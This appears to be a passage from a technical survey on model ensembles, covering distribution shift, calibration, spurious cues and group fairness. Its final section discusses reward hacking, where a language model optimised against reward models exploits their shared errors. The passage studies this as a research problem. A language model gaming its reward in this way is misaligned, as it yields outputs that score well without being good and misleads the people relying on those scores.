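So the experiment supports D'Amour and colleagues' claim about well-chosen models, but it does not show that an engineer could have chosen one in advance. An engineer who doesn't know which corruption to expect has a good reason to prefer the ensemble, because it beats a typical member on all of these tests. If the engineer knows that the images will be pixelated and has labelled examples, a single network may do better on them, but it will be less accurate than the ensemble on ordinary images.

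Choosing among the fifty smaller networks or averaging them seems to help much less than pre-training. The average BiT network scored 55.5% on pixelated images, about 30 points more than the estimated best of the fifty and far more than any method of choosing or averaging them could have reached. BiT is also larger, so pre-training may not explain the whole difference.

### The early evidence for ensembles

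The comparison with a typical network made ensembles popular for shifted data. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) was a large comparison of existing methods on classification problems, and it measured how accuracy and calibration changed under distribution shift. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.8 should be right.

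A common way to improve calibration is to adjust a trained network's confidence using held-out data. Ovadia and colleagues found that this falls short under shift, presumably because an adjustment fitted to familiar data is too small for data on which the network makes many more mistakes. Some methods that average over models did surprisingly well across a broad range of tasks. Deep ensembles were among the strongest, and most of their benefit came from the first five members.

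That study appeared a year before Wilson and Izmailov's paper and provided much of the empirical support for their recommendation. It compared methods for producing reliable probabilities from networks of ordinary size. It did not test whether an ensemble beats its best member, or whether a larger network would do as well as an ensemble.

### Why log loss improves more than accuracy

In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) followed a similar protocol with current software. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10-C, a set of corrupted copies of the test images, at the highest of five severity levels. The deep ensemble had four members, and the results are means over five repetitions.

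The study also included two methods that need fewer computing resources. MC dropout runs one network four times on each image, switching off a different random set of units each time, and averages the four predictions. BatchEnsemble has four members that share one set of weights, which each member rescales differently. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence.

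| | Accuracy, ordinary | Log loss, ordinary | Accuracy, corrupted | Log loss, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 0.24 | 55.8% | 2.55 | 32 points |
| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.15 | 57.5% | 1.68 | 21 points |
| MC dropout | 93.6% | 0.21 | 57.8% | 2.05 | 25 points |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 0.23 | 54.7% | 2.36 | 31 points |

The ensemble removed about 19% of a single network's errors on ordinary images but only about 4% on corrupted ones, where it reduced log loss by a third. Zamyatin and colleagues describe the deep ensemble as the most accurate method throughout, although MC dropout was slightly more accurate on corrupted images, by a difference within the margin of error. The ensemble clearly had the lowest log loss.

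On corrupted images, the single network had a log loss of 2.55, worse than the $\log 10$, or 2.30, it would get by giving each of the ten labels a probability of 0.1. Its loss was this high because it was overconfident. It was right 56% of the time, but its average confidence was about 88% if the calibration error consists entirely of overconfidence.

Log loss heavily penalises a confident mistake. Suppose three members of a four-model ensemble each give the correct label a probability of 0.001 and put the rest on the same wrong label, while the fourth gives the correct label 0.4.

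| | Probability of the correct label | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| Each of three members | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| Fourth member | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| Mean of the four scores | | 5.41 |
| Score of the average prediction | 0.10 | 2.30 |

On this image, one less confident member is enough to bring the ensemble's log loss below half the members' mean. The ensemble still chooses the wrong label, so its accuracy does not improve.

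Averaging also lowers confidence. The averaged prediction's highest probability is at most the mean of the members' highest probabilities, and it is lower whenever the members' top labels differ. This helps when the networks are overconfident, as they were here, but would hurt if they were already underconfident.

We can estimate how much of the improvement comes from lower confidence alone. Take the single network's answers on the corrupted images, give every answer a probability of 0.558, which is the network's actual accuracy there, and divide the remainder equally among the other nine labels. The log loss is then

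$$-0.558\,\log 0.558 \;-\; 0.442\,\log\frac{0.442}{9} \approx 1.66$$

This is slightly below the ensemble's 1.68, although every predicted label is unchanged. Doing the same with the ensemble's answers gives 1.62. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for only a small part of the ensemble's advantage in log loss. However, choosing the right confidence requires knowing the accuracy on the corrupted images, whereas an ensemble lowers its confidence without that information.

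Lower confidence on wrong answers is useful when a system passes doubtful cases to a person. If the system always acts on the most probable label, a reduction in log loss without a gain in accuracy makes no difference. Zamyatin and colleagues also tested the networks on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of the ten CIFAR-10 labels, and used low confidence as a sign that a picture did not belong. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the single network also accepted 32% of the house numbers, and the ensemble accepted 20%.

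The results for BatchEnsemble suggest that an ensemble's members need to differ from one another. On corrupted images, its members disagreed less than a twentieth as much as those of the deep ensemble, by a measure based on the entropy of their predictions. In a separate test on handwritten digits, they had nearly identical weights and predictions. BatchEnsemble had only slightly more weights than a single network and performed about the same. Training took about an hour, compared with 75 minutes for the deep ensemble and 15 for a single network. Earlier work had reported better results for BatchEnsemble with larger networks and longer training, so it may not fail at every scale.

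### One larger network instead

An ensemble of four networks uses more computation than one, so its advantage over a single member could come from its size. Abe and colleagues tested whether averaging gives any robustness that a larger single network lacks. They used existing networks: 137 of 32 designs for CIFAR-10, and 78 for ImageNet, each of a different design. They also trained five copies of each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three designs on ImageNet, and formed each ensemble from four of a design's five copies.

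Their test relies on an earlier finding about single networks. When researchers plot accuracy on a shifted test against accuracy on familiar data, the networks often lie close to a line, so one score predicts the other. Write $A_P(f)$ and $A_Q(f)$ for a model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data, and $\beta$ for the line fitted to single networks. The model's effective robustness is its height above that line:

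$$A_Q(f) - \beta\big(A_P(f)\big)$$

Suppose that each extra point of accuracy on familiar data usually comes with 1.5 extra points on shifted data. An ensemble that gains one point on familiar data and 1.5 on shifted data is more accurate on both, but its effective robustness is zero, because a single network with the same gain on familiar data would usually match it on shifted data.

Abe and colleagues found that an ensemble did no better on shifted data than one would expect of a single network with the same score on familiar data. They tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its pictures from ImageNet, and the ImageNet networks on ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as the original. When they fitted separate lines relating the two scores for single networks and ensembles, the coefficients differed by at most 1%. The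 pattern also held for log loss, the Brier score and a measure of calibration.

Abe and colleagues also tested ensembles of mixed designs. They sorted the existing networks into groups with similar accuracy and averaged four networks chosen at random from each group. These ensembles were more varied than copies of one design, but they showed no effective robustness either.

The drop in log loss that Zamyatin and colleagues measured on corrupted images is compatible with this. Their ensemble also had a lower log loss on ordinary images, so some improvement on corrupted ones was to be expected. They did not test a larger single network that matched the ensemble's score on ordinary images.

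The earlier match between an ensemble of four small networks (ResNet-18s) and one wider network also held on shifted data. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected in the same way. Their image-by-image improvements over a single small network had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.77 on CIFAR-10.1. As a control, two separate ensembles would correlate about as closely. A second pair, with a different small network, had correlations of 0.62 and 0.61, again about as high as its controls.

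These results are consistent with those from the fifty ResNet-50 networks, because the two studies used different kinds of test. On a new set of ordinary photographs, familiar accuracy predicts shifted accuracy well, so averaging networks or choosing among them can gain little. The fifty networks had the same familiar accuracy, but their accuracy on pixelated images had a spread of 2.4 points, so some were well above any line that predicts shifted accuracy from familiar accuracy, and others were well below it. A line fitted through networks of many designs could also miss a small advantage on one stress test.

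### Disagreement as a warning

Even if a larger network is equally accurate, an ensemble might still be better at recognising unfamiliar inputs, because its members can disagree. Abe and colleagues tested this by dividing the ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. For a prediction that gives label $y$ a probability $p(y)$, they define uncertainty as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_y p(y)^2$$

This is zero when all the probability is on one label and largest when it is spread evenly. For an average $\bar p$ of $M$ members,

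$$U(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} U(p_m) + V$$

where $V$ is the variance of the members' predictions, summed over the labels. Suppose two members give "malignant" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in a two-label problem. Their own uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, with a mean of 0.34. The average prediction is 0.7, which has an uncertainty of 0.42. The remaining 0.08 is the disagreement between them.

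The ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images than on familiar ones, as expected from the usual argument for ensembles. But each member was also individually more uncertain on the shifted images. When Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members were equally uncertain, the members disagreed by nearly the same amount. Any remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant.

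This weakens the case for treating disagreement as a special sign of unfamiliarity, because a familiar but ambiguous photograph can cause as much disagreement as an unfamiliar one. Disagreement can still help identify images worth checking, since it tends to be high where the members are unsure. Abe and colleagues add that, in a case where they could compute an exact Bayesian average, it did show extra disagreement on unfamiliar data, so a deep ensemble's members are a poor substitute for true samples from the posterior.

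### Why a wide network can match an ensemble

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, prove a version of this equivalence for random-feature models. With $D$ random features, such a model predicts

$$h_D(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\theta_i\,\phi(\omega_i, x)$$

Here $\phi(\omega_i, x)$ is the value of feature $i$ for input $x$, the random numbers $\omega_i$ stay fixed, and training sets the weights $\theta_i$. If there are more features than training examples, the model is overparameterised and many choices of $\theta$ fit the data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the choice with the smallest sum of squared weights.

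Now let the number of features grow without limit. The model approaches a fixed predictor $h_\infty$, which no longer depends on which random features it drew. A finite model differs from it by a random error:

$$h_D(x) = h_\infty(x) + e_D(x)$$

Dern and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions on the features, $e_D(x)$ averages to zero over the random draws at every input $x$. An infinite ensemble of finite-width models therefore makes exactly the same predictions as one infinitely wide model, since adding features also removes the random error.

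The result holds separately at each input, so no distribution shift can make the two predictors differ. If $h_\infty$ is wrong on pixelated images, both are wrong in the same way. Averaging the five random-feature models discussed earlier greatly reduced the harm from a shift aimed at one of them. By the same result, a single model with many more features should give similar protection.

Dern and colleagues show that, for finite budgets, an ensemble and a single model with the same total number of features probably differ only slightly. The equivalence is exact without regularisation and approximate with a small amount. It fails when each model has fewer features than training examples, where averaging acts as a form of regularisation. This is one reason intuitions from older ensembles of small models can mislead.

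The theory also gives the members' disagreement a precise meaning. Since $e_D$ has mean zero, the variance of the predictions at $x$ is

$$\text{var}\big(h_D(x)\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[(h_D(x) - h_\infty(x))^2\big]$$

This is the expected squared change in the prediction if the model became infinitely wide. In general, it does not measure how far $x$ is from the training data. That agrees with the results from Abe and colleagues' matched pairs, in which most of the images helped by averaging were also helped by a wider network.

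It is less certain how far this applies to ordinary neural networks, because they learn their features as well as the output weights. Dern and colleagues trained ensembles of both kinds of model on California house prices. The gap between a large ensemble and one very wide model shrank once the members had enough capacity to fit the training data, but this pattern was weaker for neural networks. Kim and colleagues' ensembles of language models are a clear exception on familiar data, where they beat the projected limit for a single network of any size. Those networks were carefully regularised, while the theory covers models with little or no regularisation.

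A single larger network may also need more compute than the ensemble it is compared with. Dern and colleagues describe the wide network in Abe and colleagues' comparison as having four times the width of a ResNet-18. Because the number of weights in most layers grows with the square of the width, it would have roughly sixteen times as many weights as one ensemble member and four times as many as the whole ensemble. The comparison shows that averaging provides no unique kind of robustness, but it does not show that a larger network achieves the same robustness more efficiently. Abe and colleagues still recommend ensembles as a reliable way to improve a network, since training a single network to the same standard is not always straightforward.

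### Model soups

With pre-trained networks, one can often average the weights of several models instead of running them all. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the same pre-trained network many times with different settings and averaged the resulting weights into one network, which takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. To make a "greedy soup", they tried the networks in order of held-out accuracy and kept each one only if adding it did not lower the accuracy of the average. With CLIP, a network pre-trained on images and captions, the greedy soup beat the best single network by about 0.7 points on ImageNet and by about 3 points on average over five shifted test sets. Averaging all the networks did slightly better still on the shifted sets, but slightly worse than the best single network on ImageNet. Ramé and colleagues' gains on OfficeHome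 came from a closely related method. Developers have since used weight averaging for language models. Meta's report on Llama 3 (2024) describes averaging models trained with different data or settings at several stages of post-training. The method depends on the shared starting point, which usually keeps the fine-tuned networks close enough for their weights to be compatible. But starting from the same network may also give them the same weaknesses, which cannot be detected by selecting networks for their accuracy on familiar data.

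## Does averaging help when models rely on misleading cues or serve groups unequally?

Averaging reduces the harm from a misleading cue when only some of the models rely on it, or when different models rely on different cues. It does little when most of the models make the same mistake. Averaging also helps some groups of people more than others, because it helps most where the models disagree, and they may disagree most on the worst-served group or on the best-served one.

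### Equally accurate models with different stereotypes

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* includes an experiment on gender stereotypes in the language model BERT. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times with different seeds, then adapted each copy 20 times to each of two tasks. The tasks were rating how similar two sentences are in meaning and deciding which of two people a pronoun refers to.

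For the first task, they measured the stereotype attached to a profession by comparing sentences such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking":

$$\Delta = \text{similarity}(\text{woman}, \text{doctor}) - \text{similarity}(\text{man}, \text{doctor})$$

For the pronoun task, $\Delta$ was the change in the probability of choosing the profession when the pronoun's gender changed. A model that doesn't associate doctors with a gender should have a $\Delta$ of about zero for that profession. D'Amour and colleagues calculated how closely each model's $\Delta$ values followed the share of women in each profession in the United States.

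| | Sentence similarity | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| Task score across 100 models | 0.87 to 0.90 (correlation with human ratings) | 96.0% to 96.5% (accuracy) |
| Correlation of $\Delta$ with the share of women | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| Rank correlation between the two rows above | 0.21 | 0.08 |

The models had nearly the same task scores, but their gender associations varied widely. The rank correlations in the last row are low, which means that a model did not need strong stereotypes to do the task well.

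D'Amour and colleagues did not average these models, but we can roughly predict the result. Since $\Delta$ is a difference between two predictions, the ensemble's $\Delta$ is the mean of its members' values. All the models' associations ran in the same direction, so averaging would leave a stereotype of intermediate strength. The ensemble's $\Delta$ could even correlate more strongly with real employment than a typical member's, because averaging removes random variation and keeps the trend that the models share. Choosing a model with a weak association would reduce the stereotype more and barely lower the task score, but only if someone had tested for stereotypes.

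The evidence from the skin-condition classifiers is weaker. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten classifiers, changing only the random starting weights of the last stage. Accuracy varied more across the classifiers within some skin types than overall, but accuracy on small groups varies more by chance. To account for this, the team shuffled the skin-type labels among the images and checked how often random groups of the same size varied as much. They did in 3% of shuffles for type IV, which had 798 images, and in 29% to 54% for the other three types, which had between 109 and 2,619 images. The team calls these results exploratory. If the four comparisons were independent, at least one would be as extreme as type IV about 11% of the time by chance.

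### Digits on misleading backgrounds

*When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Hidayat, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, directly tested how averaging affects reliance on a shortcut. Hidayat placed black handwritten digits on photographs. In the training data, each digit had its own set of backgrounds, shared with no other digit. A network could therefore classify every training image correctly by memorising backgrounds, but this became harder as the number of backgrounds grew.

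Hidayat then ran two tests on the networks. In one, the digits exchanged sets of backgrounds, so a network that had memorised the backgrounds would usually predict the wrong digit. In the other, the backgrounds were new. The table gives the accuracy of small networks with about 62,000 weights, trained with squared error.

| Backgrounds per digit | Test | One network | Average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
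| 4 | Exchanged backgrounds | 37.5% | 42.1% |
| 8 | Exchanged backgrounds | 71.3% | 88.4% |
| 4 | New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% |

With eight backgrounds per digit, averaging raised accuracy by 17 points, although the 95% confidence interval runs from 8 to 27. Most of the gain came from adding a second network. With 32 or more backgrounds, a single network was already over 91% accurate, so few errors remained for averaging to correct.

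The likely explanation is that networks differed most in how much they relied on the background when the number of backgrounds was intermediate. With four backgrounds, most networks had probably memorised them. When the backgrounds were exchanged, these networks would all name the same wrong digit and outvote the others, as the background networks did in the sheep and camel example. With eight, enough networks probably read the digit for the average to favour it.

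The results on new backgrounds fit this explanation: the average gained 22 points, compared with 5 on exchanged backgrounds. A network that has memorised four backgrounds per digit has no stored answer for a fifth, so different networks are more likely to make different mistakes, which averaging can cancel. Hidayat warns against comparing the two tests too closely, because new backgrounds both remove the shortcut and make the images less familiar.

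Hidayat also measured how often the predicted digit was the one paired with the background in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, this rate fell from 26.9% for a single network to 16.3% for the ensemble. (The ensemble's rate and its accuracy of 88.4% add up to more than 100%, so some test digits must have kept their own backgrounds, and even a perfect network would have a rate above zero.) The measurement covers only the final predictions, so we don't know how much individual networks varied in their reliance on the background.

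The gain also depended on the training loss. Most classifiers are trained with log loss. Hidayat's reported differences between the two losses imply that, with log loss and eight backgrounds per digit, one network was about 38% accurate on exchanged backgrounds and the average of eight networks was about 37% accurate. The largest gain with log loss was 5 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit. So the 17-point gain, which came in favourable conditions, is a poor guide to what a typical classifier would gain.

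In another comparison, with 16 backgrounds per digit, a single network with 369,000 weights was 25 points more accurate than an average of two networks with 349,000 weights in total. The confidence interval is again wide, from 7 to 43 points, and Hidayat had excluded runs that failed to learn the training task. But larger networks were not generally more reliable. With eight backgrounds per digit, the same large network was 27% accurate, compared with 71% for the small one, perhaps because the large network could memorise more backgrounds.

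### When there are many misleading cues

Hidayat's images contain one shortcut, but ordinary photographs may contain dozens. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* that having many shortcuts can make averaging more useful. If each network relies on different misleading cues, averaging reduces the influence of each cue, while the evidence for the right answer adds up.

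Their example is a classifier for dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, dogs are black and stand on a floor, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. The test photograph shows a brown dog on grass. One network relies on shape and background, and the other on shape and fur. They give the three animals these scores:

| | Dog | Cow | Camel |
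|---|---|---|---|
| Network using shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Network using shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Both networks are wrong, but their average is right because they make different mistakes. This can't happen with only two labels, because if both networks give the correct label a probability below one half, so does their average.

Lin and colleagues develop the example into a simplified theory in which every cue has equal weight. Stable cues always point to the right label. Under a shift, each misleading cue has a probability $p$ of losing its connection to the label, in which case it points to one of the three labels at random. Suppose two networks each use two stable cues and three misleading ones, with no cue in common. A single network can be wrong when all three of its misleading cues point to wrong labels, because at least two of them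 must then agree on one of the two wrong labels. The average has four stable cues, so it is right unless at least four of its six misleading cues agree on a wrong label.

We can count the possible cases and settle tied scores by a coin toss. With $p = 0.9$, a single network is wrong on 13.5% of examples and the average on 2.7%. (Lin and colleagues' formula gives 8.1% for the single network. It seems to omit the cases in which all three misleading cues agree.)

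Their more general result shows how much depends on the networks using different cues. Suppose each network uses $n_v$ stable cues and $n_s$ misleading ones, and let

$$t = \frac{(1-p)\,n_s + n_v}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

A network's accuracy under the shift is an increasing function of $t$. If the two networks share a fraction $\rho$ of their misleading cues, averaging their outputs replaces $t$ with

$$t\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{1+\rho}}$$

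With no shared cues, $t$ rises by 41%. With half shared, it rises by 15%, and with all shared, averaging gives no gain.

To test the theory, Lin and colleagues made images of handwritten digits with 32 coloured patches. Each patch predicted the digit perfectly in training but lost this connection with probability $p$ in the test. They trained two networks that differed only in their starting weights.

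| $p$ | First network | Second network | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 78.6% |
| 0.80 | 48.6% | 49.3% | 55.3% |
| 0.90 | 26.0% | 26.6% | 29.3% |

Each network had learned only some of the patches, and averaging helped at every level of shift. In a version with one colour cue, both networks learned the same cue and averaging helped little, as in Ramé and colleagues' results on ColoredMNIST.

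The theory assumes that misleading cues fail independently and point in random directions, which is doubtful for many real shifts. A photo of a camel in a zoo may lack sand, strong sunlight and a distant horizon all at once, and the fence, concrete and visitors may all suggest another animal. Even networks that rely on different parts of the scene would then make the same mistake.

The members also need to be similar in quality and confidence. In Lin and colleagues' calculations, averaging a good network with one that has learned no stable cues can be worse than the good network alone. A member that is much more confident than the others can dominate the average, even when it is wrong.

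They saw this second problem when they averaged the weights of the pre-trained network CLIP before and after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The fine-tuned network was overconfident, with 37% accuracy and an average confidence above 70% on one shifted test set. Averaging still raised mean accuracy over five shifted test sets to 63.0%, from 58.1% for the original network and 53.8% for the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning in a way that limits overconfidence raised the averaged model's mean accuracy to 64.9%. The averaged model was also right on many images that both networks got wrong, as in the example of the brown dog. But the two networks had different accuracies on ImageNet, 68% and 81%, so a pair that differs only in its seed may gain less.

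### When averaging helps the worst-served groups most

Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, report that averaging reduces inequality without anyone having to label the groups. They trained ensembles of 20 networks of the same design and compared the ten classes on which a single network did best with the ten on which it did worst. These are the results for ResNet-50 on two collections of small photographs:

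| | Ten best classes, one network | Ten best classes, ensemble | Ten worst classes, one network | Ten worst classes, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 92.4% | 93.5% | 50.7% | 58.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 86.2% | 87.4% | 22.0% | 28.1% |

The worst classes gained about five to seven times as much as the best ones, and they kept improving after average accuracy had levelled off at four or five members. Some of this gain may be a statistical artefact, because a network's ten worst classes will include some on which it was unlucky, and almost any other network would do better on those.

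That problem doesn't affect Ko and colleagues' experiment with CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, because they defined the groups in advance. The task was to tell blond from dark hair. About 15% of the people were blond, and only 6% of those were men. Overall accuracy rose from 92.0% to 94.0%, while accuracy on blond men rose from 9.4% to 21.8%.

This is a large improvement, but the ensemble still misclassified nearly four in five blond men. The improvement is also larger than a majority vote could achieve if the members' mean accuracy were 9.4%, because a correct vote needs at least half of the members to be right, which can happen on at most 18.9% of the images. Averaging probabilities can exceed this limit if the correct networks are more confident than the incorrect ones. Alternatively, the single network in the comparison may have been worse than a typical member.

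### When averaging widens the gap

In *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) found that averaging often helps the group that already does better. They trained ensembles of ten networks to predict a person's age group, gender or race from a photograph, and to recognise chest X-rays with no sign of disease.

One of their measures is the gap in true positive rate, or recall, the share of real positive cases that a model identifies. The table gives four of their results. The networks were trained on the FairFace photographs, and UTKFace is a similar collection from other sources. Age has two classes, divided at 40.

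| Prediction and groups | Accuracy, one network | Accuracy, ensemble | Recall gap, one network | Recall gap, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace: age, men and women | 79.4% | 81.6% | 15.3 points | 17.1 points |
| FairFace: gender, younger and older | 89.9% | 91.3% | 11.4 points | 10.7 points |
| UTKFace: age, men and women | 78.2% | 79.6% | 24.0 points | 25.5 points |
| UTKFace: gender, younger and older | 91.6% | 92.6% | 8.7 points | 8.1 points |

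Averaging improved accuracy in every case, but the recall gap widened in two and narrowed in two. Over all 15 combinations of task and group, the largest changes increased inequality. On the X-rays, the recall gap between age groups widened by only about 0.8 points, perhaps because averaging also improved overall performance very little.

Averaging can widen the gap between groups without harming either one. When the networks predicted age on FairFace, averaging raised recall for men and left it unchanged for women. It also reduced false positives for both groups, more so for women, so predictions became more accurate for both.

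In a screening test, an improvement for one group need not harm the other. But if a system ranks people for a limited number of places, a group whose recall does not improve can lose places to one whose recall does.

### Why the findings differ

Both teams found that averaging helps where the members disagree. In Ko and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, two ResNet-18 networks disagreed on 40% of the images in the ten worst classes and 8% in the ten best. Schweighofer and colleagues measured disagreement by the gap in log loss between the average and its members. This gap differed substantially between groups in the tasks where averaging changed inequality, and very little in the other tasks.

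They then created such a difference using pictures of shirts and T-shirts. Each input contained the same picture twice for one group and two different pictures of the same kind of garment for the other, so the networks had more features to choose from in the second group and disagreed more on it. Averaging raised overall accuracy from 89.4% to 92.4%, but nearly all the benefit went to the group with two different pictures, and the recall gap grew from 8.0 to 13.3 points.

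The results are compatible because a group can have a high error rate for different reasons. If there are few training examples of blond men, each network may misclassify different images of them, and averaging can correct some of these errors. If a group's images carry too little information, or all the networks have learned the same wrong cue, the networks make the same errors and averaging does not correct them. The error rate alone does not distinguish these cases, but measuring how much the networks disagree within each group helps.

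The studies also used different groups and measures. Ko and colleagues mostly used the classes that the network had to recognise as their groups, and compared changes in accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues grouped people by age, gender and race, and measured gaps between the groups' rates. Neither team ran its full analysis on the other's data, so we can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the choice of groups and measures.

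### A condition for preserving recall

Rystrøm, Fu and Russell (2025), in *OxEnsemble*, give a condition under which voting cannot lower any group's recall. Theisen and colleagues proved that voting does not reduce accuracy if an ensemble meets a condition called competence, and *OxEnsemble* applies that condition separately to the positive cases in each group. For example, if the condition holds for every group and every member has a recall of at least 70% in every group, the ensemble's recall is also at least 70% in every group.

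The condition does not prevent gaps from widening. If voting raises one group's recall from 85% to 95% and another's from 80% to 82%, both groups benefit, but the gap grows from 5 to 13 points.

When the members make independent errors, the condition holds if their recall in each group is above 50%. Real members' errors are not independent, but in tests on two medical image collections, Rystrøm and colleagues found no group that met the condition when the required recall was below 50%. Recall for blond men in CelebA was far below 50%, so the theory did not guarantee that averaging would help them, although it happened to.

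Small groups need a margin for sampling error. If the validation data contain $m$ positive cases from a group and the test data contain $n$, the recall required in validation is

$$0.5 + \frac{z}{2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}}$$

where $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. With 100 cases in each set, the required recall is about 62%. With 25 in each, it is about 73%.

Schweighofer and colleagues tried to narrow the gaps after training. Giving some members more weight did not reliably help, but setting a separate decision threshold for each group worked better. For age prediction on FairFace, it reduced the ensemble's recall gap between men and women from 17.1 to 15.7 points, close to the gap for a single network, while accuracy stayed at about 82%. On UTKFace, thresholds chosen on FairFace did not reduce the gaps to the 5-point target because the data had shifted.

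Rystrøm and colleagues object that using separate thresholds requires knowing each person's group, which a medical image may not record, and having enough labelled data to set a threshold for every group. They instead adjust each ensemble member to meet a recall requirement before it votes.

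## What happens when a system is optimised against an average of reward models?

Optimising a language model against an average of several reward models usually gives better results than optimising it against one. But the language model still learns to exploit any error that all the reward models share.

A reward model is a language model adapted to give a numerical score $r(x, y)$ to an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Developers train it on pairs of answers that people or other models have compared, so that the preferred answer gets the higher score. They can then use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes $n$ answers and the system returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model itself to write answers that score highly. They usually include a penalty for moving away from the starting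 model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model being trained, the KL divergence measures how far its probabilities have moved from those of $\pi_0$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

### Why optimisation is a severe test

Optimising against a reward model comes close to choosing inputs to make it fail, which nobody did in the tests on blurred images or unfamiliar mice. Optimisation favours answers with high scores, and some answers score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. As RLHF continues, the answers also become less like the ones in the reward model's training data. Researchers call it reward hacking or overoptimisation when the score keeps rising but the true quality stops improving or falls.

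A small calculation shows how averaging can help. Suppose the true quality of a language model's answers follows a standard normal distribution, and each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with variance $v$. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the highest-scoring of 16 answers has an expected quality of $1.77/\sqrt{1+v}$.

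| Source of the scores | Error variance | Expected quality of the chosen answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect scores | 0 | 1.77 |
| One reward model | 1 | 1.25 |
| Average of five, independent errors | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| Average of five, half of the error variance shared | 0.6 | 1.40 |
| Unlimited number, half of the error variance shared | 0.5 | 1.44 |

When the reward models share half of their error variance, averaging five of them already gives most of the possible benefit. This calculation is optimistic because it assumes errors are no larger on strange answers than on ordinary ones. If they are larger, searching through more answers can make the chosen one worse.

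### Twenty-five reward models with nearly equal accuracy

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models are underspecified. They pre-trained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which also determined the sample of text each copy saw. They then fine-tuned every copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each size and task.

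The tasks were to summarise Reddit posts, reply helpfully in a conversation, and summarise articles without adding anything the article doesn't support. The table gives the mean validation accuracy of each group of 25 and the standard deviation between models, in percentage points.

| Weights per reward model | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Factual summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
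| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

The reward models in each group were nearly equally accurate, but they often chose different answers. Given the same 16 Reddit summaries or helpful replies, two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the same one 39% to 45% of the time. Two that shared a pretraining run agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Two models choosing at random would agree 6% of the time.

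Disagreement of this kind would be harmless if the two chosen answers were equally good, so the scores are more informative. When a reward model with 3 billion weights was used to choose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it scored the chosen summary 2.21 points higher than a random one on average. The gain was 1.96 points when measured by other reward models from the same pretraining run, and 1.68 points when measured by models pretrained with a different seed. About a quarter of the apparent gain disappeared with the change of pretraining seed, and checking the choice with a model from the same run would have revealed less than half of that drop.

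As training went on, RLHF made the reward models disagree even more about how to rank the language model's answers, especially when the penalty for moving away from the starting model was weak.

### Combining the scores

Before combining scores, one has to deal with a peculiarity of preference data. The usual training method assumes that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

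$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The predicted preference between two responses to a prompt depends only on the difference between their scores. Adding any amount $C(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt $x$ leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Training therefore doesn't determine these offsets, and each reward model can end up with different ones.

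Suppose two reward models score the same two answers to a prompt, and we then add 5 to both of the first model's scores.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward model | 1.0 | 0.0 | A |
| Second reward model | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.3 | A |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.0 | A |
| Mean after adding 5 to the first model | 3.1 | 2.8 | A |
| Minimum after adding 5 to the first model | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |

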